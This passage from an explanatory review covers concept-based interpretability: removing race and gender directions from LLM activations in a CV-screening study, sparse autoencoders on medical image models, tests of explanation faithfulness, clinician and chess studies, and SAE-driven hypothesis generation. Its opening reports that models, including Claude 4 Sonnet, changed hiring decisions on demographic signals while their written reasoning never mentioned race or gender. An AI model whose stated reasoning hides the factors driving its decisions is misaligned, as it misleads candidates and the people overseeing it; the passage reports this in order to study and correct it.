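The instruction worked with simple prompts. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

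To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks used difference in means, one of the methods in *AxBench*, to find the direction between two groups, such as men and women, in a separate set of artificial examples. They then changed every activation v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups average 2 and 6 along the direction, b is 4, so an activation at 5.5 moves to 4 and so does one at 1.5. All candidates end up with the same value. The researchers did this for race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

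The difference in interview rates fell below 2.5% in all four open models tested, and was typically under 1%. The intervention also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. A cruder version, which set the value along the direction to zero, left some models unable to give valid answers.

The correction also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni group. Deleting names from the CVs would not have removed that clue.

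This is grade-three evidence when the method is compared with the obvious baseline, a written instruction, but the study did not compare it with further training. The directions came from labelled examples, not from an SAE. Employers who use a commercial model through its public interface can't apply the correction because they can't access the activations.

### Legitimate cues, proxies and unknown biases

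A concept may be a shortcut in one task and a legitimate cue in another. Parental leave should not affect how a model ranks job applications, but a payroll model must account for it. In medicine, a patient's sex may be a valid clue for one disease and a misleading one for another. In SHIFT, the person who reads the features decides which ones are shortcuts, so the results depend on how well that person understands the task.

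Removing a concept can also leave proxies, other cues that carry the same information. If an employer removes "parental leave" from a model, the model may still penalise any one-year gap between jobs. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that removing a concept does not guarantee fairness, because a trait can be entangled with information the task requires. It also warns that removing too little can give a false sense of protection. The alumni groups in the hiring study are an encouraging exception, but they came from only four colleges.

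A way of choosing features that works for one bias may not work for another, so an engineer needs a separate test for each. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed SAE features from Gemma-2-9B to reduce stereotypes. For stereotypes about race, gender and professions, choosing features by their estimated effect on the answer worked without harming the model's ability to recognise which group a name suggests. For stereotypes about education, choosing features that merely correlated with the group worked better.

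Tests of a model's behaviour can also understate the distinctions it makes internally. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) argues that this happens often, and describes an "expertise" direction that changed models' hiring decisions when researchers steered with it. But an internal distinction alone is weak evidence of discrimination, since the audio grader recognised gender and hardly used it.

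Nearly all these experiments began with a bias the researchers already knew about, so they could have used simpler tools, such as deleting gendered words or comparing CVs that differ only in the name. The necklaces on mannequins are an exception, but they are only grade-one evidence because nobody has shown that removing this link improves a classifier. In a grade-three test, one team would search for a planted shortcut with an SAE and another would search for it by studying the classifier's errors.

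None of these cases comes from a system in use. The speaking-test study used real exam answers but research graders. The hiring study found bias in commercial models, but it used altered CVs and no detailed job descriptions, and it tested the correction only on open models. Neither study reports that an exam board or employer changed a decision because of its findings.

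## What has been shown in medicine?

Doctors already read images in terms of concepts, such as bone spurs, bleeding and the shape of a tumour's edge, so medicine was an obvious place to try concept explanations. Self-explaining models, which include concept bottleneck models, are built to give reasons for their answers. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly half of the research papers on self-explaining AI dealt with medical images. Medicine also has an advantage over safety assessments of language models, because a doctor can check whether a sign is in the picture. Several recent studies have nevertheless left this check to language models.

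### The early experiments

In 2017, Kim and colleagues found that a network for grading diabetic retinopathy relied on the right signs at level 4 but also gave weight to a misleading kind of aneurysm at level 1. The signs they tested included scars from laser treatment.

A medically correct concept can still be hard to interpret. For example, doctors use lasers to treat advanced disease, so a laser scar is evidence that a doctor has already diagnosed it. A network that relies on scars may grade treated patients correctly but miss the disease in someone who has never seen a specialist.

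Kim and colleagues consulted one medical expert and did not compare TCAV with a simpler check, such as counting the misleading aneurysms in the level 1 photographs that the network got wrong and in those it got right. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) studied the same disease using 20 sets of contrast pictures for each concept, far fewer than the 500 repetitions that Kim and colleagues typically used.

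The knee X-ray experiment of Koh and colleagues did have a baseline. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Another network, which learned to predict the ten concepts but did not have to base its answer on them, had an error of 0.425. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the extra information in the radiologists' labels rather than from the bottleneck.

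Simulated corrections to two concepts reduced the error to about 0.3, but knee arthritis is a favourable case. Radiologists use the same signs to assign the severity grade, so each corrected sign gives the model part of the answer. The researchers also used separate X-rays to choose the order of corrections in advance, so the first two concepts were presumably among the most useful. A radiologist working under time pressure might correct different ones.

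A radiologist could also correct the grade directly, which takes one correction instead of two. The bottleneck would be justified only if the corrected model graded more accurately than the radiologist. Koh and colleagues see a hint of this in their results, because most of the recorded concept values came from a single radiologist, but they say that only careful studies with people could establish it.

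### Sparse autoencoders on scans and X-rays

In recent work, researchers have often trained SAEs on medical models instead of collecting concept labels. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland et al., 2026) uses CT and MRI scans. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur et al., 2025) examines MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre et al., 2025) examines MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports.

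| Study | Data for the SAE | Comparison | Who judged the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues | 909,873 image slices from 1,844 scans at ten institutions | The original activations and a model with random weights | A medical vision-language model |
| Bouzid and colleagues | 158,555 chest X-ray cases from one hospital | Chance | GPT-4o, which saw only text |
| Renzulli and colleagues | Chest X-rays from one hospital | MedCLIP's original activations | A medical vision-language model and statistical scores |

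Renzulli and colleagues report that their SAE features were easier to interpret than MedCLIP's original features, and that each was more likely to represent a single concept.

Wesp and colleagues tested how much useful information a few features keep. They trained SAEs on two image models, including BiomedParse, which specialises in biomedical images, and used the features to recognise anatomy. BiomedParse's full activations gave an AUC of 0.907, and ten SAE features retained 87.8% of that AUC.

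That percentage overstates the result because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. If it is a simple ratio, the AUC with ten features was about 0.80, and guessing would count as keeping 55%. The ten features kept about 73% of the improvement over guessing, which is still a lot for ten numbers in place of 1,536.

SAEs could reconstruct up to 91.5% of the variance in the activations of the control model, which had random weights, but the AUC for recognising anatomy never exceeded 0.651. So in medical images too, good reconstruction does not show that the features are meaningful.

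Wesp and colleagues used the vision-language model MedGemma to name the features, giving it five images that strongly activated each feature, along with facts such as the type of scan and the organs shown. In a separate run, MedGemma was given the same images and had to pick the right description out of five. It picked correctly for 70 of 100 features from BiomedParse and 83 of 100 from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, compared with the 20 of 100 expected from guessing.

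This was an easy test. It used only the 100 features that scored best for coherence, from a dictionary of 8,192. The wrong answers were descriptions of other features, chosen at random, so MedGemma may often have had to choose between quite different parts of the body. MedGemma also judged each description on the images used to write it, so the test could not show whether the feature was active on images that the description does not fit.

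The larger problem for clinical use is that the scans are of normal anatomy, with cases of disease excluded. A feature for "CT of the abdomen" can help someone search an archive, but a radiologist can recognize such an image at a glance. In the one example search, for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient, the features from DINOv3 found the right part of the body, but those from BiomedParse returned images of the chest. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

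Bouzid and colleagues looked for features closer to clinical work and found some for collapsed lung tissue, enlarged hearts and the placement of chest tubes, but clear features were rare. GPT-4o labeled the features and used those labels to predict the features' activity. The researchers scored the predictions on a combined measure of precision and recall, where guessing gives about 0.5. Only 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5.

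The labels also tended to be too general. Seventeen features shared the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings". One of the clearest features was for the word "however" in reports, from which an analyst can learn about writing style but little about lungs.

GPT-4o received only the text that went with each X-ray, because the researchers doubted it could read the images reliably. MAIRA-2 can receive a patient's earlier report as well as the new X-ray, so a feature labelled "fluid around the lungs" might respond to fluid in the image or to a mention of it in the earlier report. A hospital would need to know which, because a model that repeats earlier reports will miss new fluid and keep reporting fluid that has gone.

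Bouzid and colleagues also tried steering MAIRA-2 with the clearer features. They hoped this could eventually stop such models from inventing details, such as a note that the radiologist had spoken to another doctor. Some interventions changed only the intended part of the report, while others changed something else or had no visible effect. They again used a language model to judge these changes.

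The pathology work that these papers cite is at an earlier stage. Bouzid and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which Le and colleagues trained an SAE on a model for microscope images of tissue and judged several of its concepts by inspection, which is grade-one evidence. An older approach, regression concept vectors, replaces yes-or-no concepts with measurements. According to *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), this approach identified contrast and correlation as the most relevant concepts in one classification task. These are statistics of image texture, which a doctor would find harder to check than a concept such as "enlarged nuclei".

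### What expert labels cost

The 2021 review also warns that concept labels are hard to obtain in medical imaging. The knee data required more than 360,000 expert ratings, and few hospitals could repeat that for every disease. SAEs avoid this work, but someone still has to confirm that their features are named correctly.

That check could be fairly quick. At one minute per feature, a radiologist could check the 100 descriptions from Wesp and colleagues in less than two hours for either model, and the 288 clearest features in MAIRA-2 in about five. This would replace a language model's opinion of an X-ray with a doctor's, but it would not show that a model relies on the features.

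Developers can also use labels that doctors already produce. Fotopoulos (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, describes networks built around standard reporting schemes for breast and thyroid images, and others that report properties such as a nodule's shape or margin. Where radiologists routinely record these properties, labelling should take little extra work. But such a model can only use what is on the reporting form, which may leave out an important sign.

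### Testing the explanations with ConceptSMILE

An explanation can use the right medical words and still have little to do with the image. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) developed tests for this problem in *ConceptSMILE*. They tried them on 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four public collections, using three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

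The researchers tested two systems that report these three concepts. One was MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and the other was Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that they asked about the concepts in a fixed prompt. ConceptSMILE can test any system that gives a score for a concept, because it does not use activations.

A program divides each photograph into about seven regions and makes 50 copies with different regions blacked out. It records how much each concept's score changes, then trains a small statistical model to predict that change based on which regions are blacked out. The small model shows which regions most affect each concept's score. It explained about 85% of the variation in MedSAM's scores but only 51% for Qwen, so the results for Qwen are based on a rougher approximation.

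The location test compares the important regions with the regions that contain the concept. For MedSAM and blood vessels, the AUC was between 0.59 and 0.91, depending on the collection and on how the program weighted the altered copies. For lesions, it was between 0.18 and 0.41. Mollapour and colleagues describe the lesion results as variable and point out that lesions are often small and scattered. But random errors would give AUCs around 0.5, and every lesion result was below that, which means the regions that mattered most for the "lesion" score tended to be the ones without lesions.

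**Stability.** The researchers added a date or an NHS logo to the photographs and checked whether the important regions stayed the same. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions that were important both before and after the change, divided by the number that were important in at least one case. For example, if five regions were important before and five after, with three in common, the index is 3/7, or 0.43. For MedSAM's optic disc, the index was at least 0.96 when they added a date. For its blood vessels, it fell to between 0.25 and 0.43 when they added the logo, which shows that irrelevant marks can change an explanation.

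If a concept's score depends on the evidence in the image, hiding more of the concept should change the score more. The researchers therefore measured the correlation between the amount hidden and the change in score. For Qwen and blood vessels, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.71 and statistically significant in all four collections. For MedSAM, it was significant in only three or four of the twelve combinations of concept and collection, depending on the weighting.

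An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Qwen's explanations for lesions hardly changed when the researchers added a date, with an index of at least 0.98. But hiding the lesions was not significantly related to the lesion score in any collection. The explanations may have been stable partly because they depended little on the lesions.

Mollapour and colleagues call the third test "faithfulness", but it does not show whether a concept affects a diagnosis. Neither system made a diagnosis in the study. A diagnostic model could detect lesions perfectly, pass all three tests, and still base its diagnosis on the type of camera. To find out, the researchers would also have to change the concept and see whether the diagnosis changed.

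The tests are also crude. Seven regions are too few to isolate a tiny lesion, and a black patch does not look like anything a doctor would see in an eye. No clinicians took part. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the study as a first technical demonstration.

The researchers had wanted to include Google's Gemini, but left it out because sending it large numbers of altered retinal images seemed to trigger the provider's safety or usage restrictions. A hospital that wants to run this kind of audit on a commercial model may need the provider's permission first.

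### Moving to another hospital

A medical model may work well in one hospital and fail in another with different equipment or patients. Concept explanations can fail in the same way, as with the SAE feature that recognised "living room" in English but not in French.

Koh and colleagues tested a similar problem with birds. They pasted each species onto one kind of background for training, such as robins against the sky, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, compared with 48% for the best bottleneck models. The bottleneck helped because many species share attributes such as black wings, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training and was less correlated with any one of them.

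Hospital data may not have this property. Suppose a specialist clinic treated nearly all the patients with severe arthritis in the training data. Most of the large bone spurs will then appear in X-rays from that clinic's machine, and the model can learn to associate the machine with bone spurs as easily as with severe arthritis. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on which concepts the model uses and on what changes between training and use.

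Wesp and colleagues reserved all scans from three of their ten institutions for the final test. Their features were useful on these images from unfamiliar institutions, at least for finding similar images of normal anatomy. The most similar images found with five BiomedParse features had an average similarity of 0.954 to the original, compared with 0.976 with the full activations. However, a single feature gave 0.93, so this measure may not be sensitive enough to reveal a serious loss of detail.

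Mollapour and colleagues found that results for the same concept varied between collections. For MedSAM's blood vessel concept, the correlation was about 0.5 in one collection and 0.13 in another, though much of this difference could be chance because each collection supplied ten photographs. The researchers also changed the contrast of a single photograph or hid a small part of it, as a blink would. The program's predictions for the optic disc were sometimes worse than always guessing the average change. Poor image quality could therefore make an explanation unreliable even within one hospital.

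### Cancer imaging and clinical use

A broader review by Fotopoulos covers 371 studies of explainable AI for cancer images, published between 2017 and 2024. It includes all explanation methods, most commonly heatmaps and scores for the importance of each input. It excludes microscope images and the close-up skin images that dermatologists use, so its figures do not apply to pathology or dermatology.

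The review places only seven studies (1.9%) in its category for models based on concepts, typical examples or causes. That count somewhat understates the use of concepts, which is still a small part of this field, because the review includes some concept bottleneck models among its 37 hybrid models.

About half of the studies (193) reported some check of their explanations. The most common check was to ask doctors or other users, who usually judged only whether an explanation seemed reasonable. This can favour explanations that users expect over explanations that accurately describe how the model made its prediction. Ten studies used quantitative measures alone, and 74 combined several kinds of check. Many of the quantitative measures assessed the model's predictions rather than the explanations.

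Only 65 studies (17.5%) shared their code, so other researchers would have trouble repeating most of this work. The rate was 15.8% up to 2023 and rose slightly to 19% in 2024.

Forty-five studies (12.1%) reported connecting their model to a decision support system, which is software that advises doctors about patients. This became more common in 2024, when 34 of 200 studies reported it and another 69 discussed or planned it. But Fotopoulos concludes that few models reached clinical use. Connecting a model to the software also does not show that a doctor used the explanation or that patients benefited.

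Stronger evidence would come from a prospective study, in which researchers fix the method before following new patients. Such studies are rare in medical AI. Fotopoulos cites a review of more than 900 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale. Of 717 radiology devices, 33 (5%) had undergone prospective testing, and 56 (8%) had undergone testing that involved a person working with the system. These figures concern whole devices, whether or not they explain their answers. Mollapour and colleagues say that ConceptSMILE still needs prospective testing and studies of whether its explanations help eye doctors notice a model's mistakes.

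## Do concept explanations help people decide better?

An explanation can affect a doctor in at least four ways. The doctor may like it, trust the model more because of it, get better at predicting what the model will do, or make more correct diagnoses. Each effect can occur without the others. For example, a doctor may find a list of signs clear and reassuring but still miss the same tumours as before, or learn to predict a model's answers perfectly without knowing which are right.

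### Predicting what a model will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people predict the answers of three image classifiers, using 1,150 participants recruited online. The first classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

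In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the network's answers, and most also saw an explanation of each answer. Everyone then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without explanations, since some explanations would have given the answer away. In the wolf and fox tasks, the network was wrong about half of the pictures, so recognizing the animal was little help in predicting the network's answer.

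Colin and colleagues tested only heatmaps. Fel and colleagues later used the same tasks to test CRAFT and an earlier automatic method, ACE. Each score below is the accuracy of people who saw an explanation divided by the accuracy of people who saw none, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped.

| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
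| Best heatmap for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the wolf task, people predicted the network's answers correctly an average of 62% of the time without an explanation and 94% of the time with CRAFT. Showing concepts alone helped only slightly more than the best heatmap, so part of the gain came from also showing where each concept was.

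On the leaf task, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmap was about one percentage point. The figures for heatmaps and for no explanation are identical in the two papers, so Fel and colleagues seem to have compared new participants with those from the earlier study. Differences between the two groups of online recruits could easily explain a lead of one percentage point, but not a rise from 62% to 94%.

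No method helped people on the fox task. People who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 52% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 60% for people who saw none. Colin and colleagues had suggested that heatmaps fail on such tasks because they show where the important part of a picture is, such as an ear, but not what about it matters, such as its pointed shape. CRAFT is meant to supply that information, so its failure suggests that the missing information is not the only problem. This result is more worrying for an auditor than the other two, because the fox task tested whether people understood a network's mistakes.

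The map unrelated to the network served as a placebo. It highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture, and the low scores of the people who saw it show that people did not improve just because they had something extra to look at. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence is weak. Compared with the group that saw no explanations, the placebo group was about three percentage points less accurate on wolves and slightly more accurate on leaves.

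Automatic scores are a poor substitute for these experiments. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps with higher scores for faithfulness (how well they reflect what drives the network's answer) were no more useful to people and may have been less useful. They also describe an earlier study with artificial images in which concept explanations did not help people identify the features a network relied on.

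### Dermatologists and melanoma

Dermatologists are a good group for studying decisions because a biopsy can show whose diagnosis was right. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Of these, 17 used image-based explanations and eight used written explanations with concepts familiar to dermatologists.

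In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues trained a network to predict signs of melanoma and of harmless moles, using 3,611 images on which fourteen dermatologists had marked these signs. The system diagnosed melanoma if the network found at least two melanoma signs, so it was a kind of concept bottleneck model. Its explanation listed the signs, such as "grey patterns", outlined them on the image, and gave the system's confidence.

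The study had 116 participants and three phases. Clinicians diagnosed images on their own, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 66.2% alone and 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. But the explanation increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%.

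Clinicians' trust in the system was not closely tied to its confidence. In the final phase, they rated their trust at 6.95 out of 10 when the system reported high confidence and 6.96 when it reported low confidence. When the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the system gave the signs the clinician had chosen. That response is natural, but it does little to help clinicians catch errors when both are wrong for the same reason.

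The explanations also reflected a quirk in the image labels. The system's most common explanation for a harmless mole was "melanoma simulator", a label that one dermatologist had chosen for most of the moles. Many participants disagreed with that label.

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. The difference was statistically significant and amounts to about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

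This is the right comparison for grade three, since a diagnosis without an explanation is the obvious simpler tool. However, the dermatologists saw the explanations in the second phase, on the same 16 images, so some may have improved just because they had a second look. Chanda and colleagues cite studies showing that doctors are bad at recognising medical images they have seen before. Those studies concern radiology, though, and forgetting an image doesn't rule out the effects of practice or a change in attention. Giving a random half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have helped separate these effects. A placebo explanation, like the one Colin and colleagues used, would have shown whether the content of the explanations mattered.

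The conditions were also unlike those in a clinic. Half of the images showed melanomas, whereas most moles a dermatologist sees are clearly harmless. Participants had no information about the patient.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanations did better the second time. The later system was more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. The system also showed only the explanation it was most confident in, instead of every sign it had detected. The researchers changed all these things at once, so the study can't show whether shorter explanations are better or which change mattered.

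The two studies also differ on who benefits. In the earlier one, clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifier) gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely practised it showed the largest decline. The later study found no relationship between years of experience and benefit.

### When an explanation makes wrong advice more persuasive

A readable reason can encourage overreliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. A doctor given only the label "melanoma" has to look for the evidence. If the system's output also includes "because of grey patterns on the left", the doctor may look for grey patterns, find something that could pass for them, and stop looking.

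Suppose a doctor sees 100 cases, each with two possible diagnoses, and the system's advice is right in 80 and wrong in 20. Rejecting wrong advice therefore leads to the right diagnosis.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct diagnoses | 64 + 12 = 76 | 68 + 8 = 76 |

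The explanation makes the doctor follow the system in 80 cases instead of 72, but accuracy does not change. In general, if the advice is right in a share p of cases, the change in accuracy is

p × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

Here the change in average accuracy is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 percentage points. When advice is usually right, an explanation can make people much more likely to accept wrong advice and still leave average accuracy unchanged. A hospital should therefore ask for separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice.

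The 2024 melanoma study allows a rough version of this calculation. With explanations, the clinicians' overall agreement with the system rose from 77.1% to 79.5%, and their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 67.9%. If the system was right about 81% of the images they saw, as it was on its test set, they agreed with its correct diagnoses about 80% of the time without explanations and 82% with them. Together, the changes would raise the clinicians' accuracy by about half a percentage point, roughly in line with the small increase Chanda and colleagues measured.

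The rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9, so the study doesn't establish overreliance, but it can't rule out a serious amount of it either. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of overreliance, because clinicians may make the same mistake without any advice. A better measure would be how often clinicians who were right on their own switch to a wrong answer after seeing the system's explanation.

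People may also scrutinize a diagnosis less when they and the system make the same mistake. In the eye-tracking study, when the system gave a diagnosis without an explanation, dermatologists' eyes settled on an average of about 20 points if they disagreed with it and 14 if they agreed. With explanations, both averages rose, to about 23 and 17, but the gap remained.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, notes that doctors can't solve this problem just by reading explanations carefully, because an explanation that fits what a clinician expects looks the same whether or not it is faithful. When two methods give conflicting explanations, the review advises radiologists to look at the validation data and report the conflict rather than pick the explanation that matches their intuition, which introduces confirmation bias.

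The two melanoma systems show how this can happen even with well-designed concepts. In the 2024 system, the diagnosis followed from the number of melanoma signs, so the listed signs were the reason for it, although the network might have detected them from the wrong cues. For the 2025 system, Chanda and colleagues added a separate output for the diagnosis so that the network could also learn from images without marked signs. This made the system more accurate, but it also lets the network diagnose melanoma for reasons other than the signs it lists. The study with the better result for doctors therefore used explanations with a weaker connection to the diagnosis. An explanation can be useful to a doctor if it points to real signs, even when it isn't faithful to the model's reasoning, but it is then less help to someone checking why the model reached its answer.

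### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

Concepts can also teach people something they can use later without the model. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that represented new chess concepts, then looked for positions that illustrated each one.

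Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points, after seeing only a few examples. This measured change in performance is much stronger evidence than a rating of how helpful they found the concepts.

However, each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. If the researchers divided these equally between the three stages, a gain of 6 points is one more correct answer out of 16, and a gain of 42 points is five more out of 12. The smallest gain could easily be due to luck or a slightly easier set of puzzles.

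The study describes no control group. The grandmasters might have improved after studying AlphaZero's moves in any unusual positions, by learning its general style or becoming more willing to consider strange moves. To test whether the extracted concepts made the difference, the researchers could have shown other players of similar strength the same number of AlphaZero's solutions from randomly chosen positions, then tested both groups on the same new puzzles.

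The puzzles counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so they measured how well the grandmasters had learned to agree with it. That standard is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero plays better than any person, but it would be a poor one for a hospital or an employer, because people who learned a biased model's concepts would score higher as they picked up its bias. Even in chess, the study did not test whether the grandmasters won more games afterward.

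## Have they led to new scientific findings?

Scientific discovery is in one respect an easier test for concept methods than auditing, because a scientist who gets an idea from a network can test it without the network, for example by publishing new headlines and counting the clicks. An auditor who thinks a feature means "this is a test" has no comparable independent check, since the claim is about the model itself.

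Rediscovering a known fact shows that a method can work. A method may also propose a new hypothesis, which becomes a secure finding only when other researchers confirm it.

### From a feature to a tested hypothesis

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes this route and is the main example that Peng and colleagues use. Its method, HypotheSAEs, works on any set of texts that each have an outcome, such as a click rate. An existing language model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers train an SAE with roughly a thousand features on these lists. They then select the features that predict the outcome using a regression with a penalty, adjusting the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.

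GPT-4o reads texts on which a remaining feature is strongly active and texts on which it is weakly active, and proposes a concept that distinguishes the two groups, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". A cheaper language model then marks which texts in a fresh set contain the concept, and a second regression tests whether the concept predicts the outcome in those texts.

A poor label can spoil a good feature, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Then

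S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the smaller of recall and precision) / (the smaller of the shares of texts without the feature and without the labelled concept)

For example, suppose a feature is active on 10% of headlines. Those headlines beat a rival headline 64% of the time, and the rest do so 48% of the time, so S(feature) is 0.16. If the label also applies to 10% of headlines, with recall and precision of 95%, δ is 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.06, so the win rates of headlines with and without the label must differ by at least 0.10. With recall and precision of 80%, δ is 0.22, which is larger than S(feature), so the theorem no longer guarantees any difference. The significant headline hypotheses in the study had differences of 0.09 to 0.26, so the check on fresh texts matters more than the theorem.

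### How HypotheSAEs compared with its rivals

Movva and colleagues tested three other methods on the same data. BERTopic groups texts into topics, NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and names its neurons, and HypoGeniC prompts a language model to generate hypotheses from labelled examples. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were statistically significant on fresh texts, after a correction for testing 20 at once.

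| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

To limit costs, the researchers gave NLParam and HypoGeniC only part of the training data for reviews and speeches. That can't explain HypotheSAEs' lead on headlines, which was its largest, because every method had the full training set there. Running HypotheSAEs on the speeches cost $1.29, compared with $11.02 for HypoGeniC, $69.92 for NLParam and $0.19 for BERTopic.

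This is grade-three evidence for SAEs as a source of hypotheses. HypotheSAEs was also tested on a problem with a known answer, where the outcome was whether a Wikipedia article belonged to any of five chosen topics. It recovered two topics exactly and came close on the other three. For one of those three, it returned New York State highways when the topic was roads across the Northeast.

Some of the hypotheses were unsurprising rediscoveries, such as that Republicans talked more about illegal immigration, or that diners who plan to return leave good reviews. Others added to earlier research. A list of 300 phrases from a classic study of the speeches predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding the SAE's 33 significant hypotheses (out of 100 for this test) raised it to 0.74. Earlier work had found that negative words in headlines attract clicks, and HypotheSAEs proposed more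 specific kinds of negative content, such as situations that cause embarrassment.

These are new hypotheses that passed a first test, which the same team ran on data from the same source. Upworthy, the website that published the headlines, randomly showed each reader one of two versions, so a difference in clicks came from the headline. But the versions usually differ in several ways, and a surprising headline may also be vaguer. A stronger test would use new headlines written to differ only in surprise.

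Hidden groups in the data can also produce misleading results. For example, if political headlines contain more questions and also get fewer clicks, a regression may wrongly suggest that questions reduce clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers account for such background variables when selecting features.

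### Features in protein models

Protein language models learn patterns in the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn patterns in text. Biologists have recorded what many parts of proteins do, so researchers can compare the models' features with these records.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of the protein model ESM-2. Each of the model's six layers has 320 neurons, and each SAE had 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein annotations. They counted a feature as matching a concept if a combined score for precision and recall exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

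Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons up to 15. But there were 32 times as many features as neurons, and the shares that matched were much closer, at about 25% of features and 14% of neurons. The test may also have missed neurons that represent a concept with strongly negative values, because Simon and Zou looked only for high values.

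Their other baseline, new SAEs trained on ESM-2 with its weights shuffled, is more convincing. No feature matched any of the biological concepts, although hundreds responded to particular amino acids. The matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, not just on having a large dictionary.

A feature can match a concept while covering only a small part of it. One feature is active at two positions in a region of certain enzymes that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is only 0.011 when counted by amino acid, but Simon and Zou counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which gave a recall of 1. This scoring is sensible for a specialised feature, but the name of the whole region would still be too broad a label for it.

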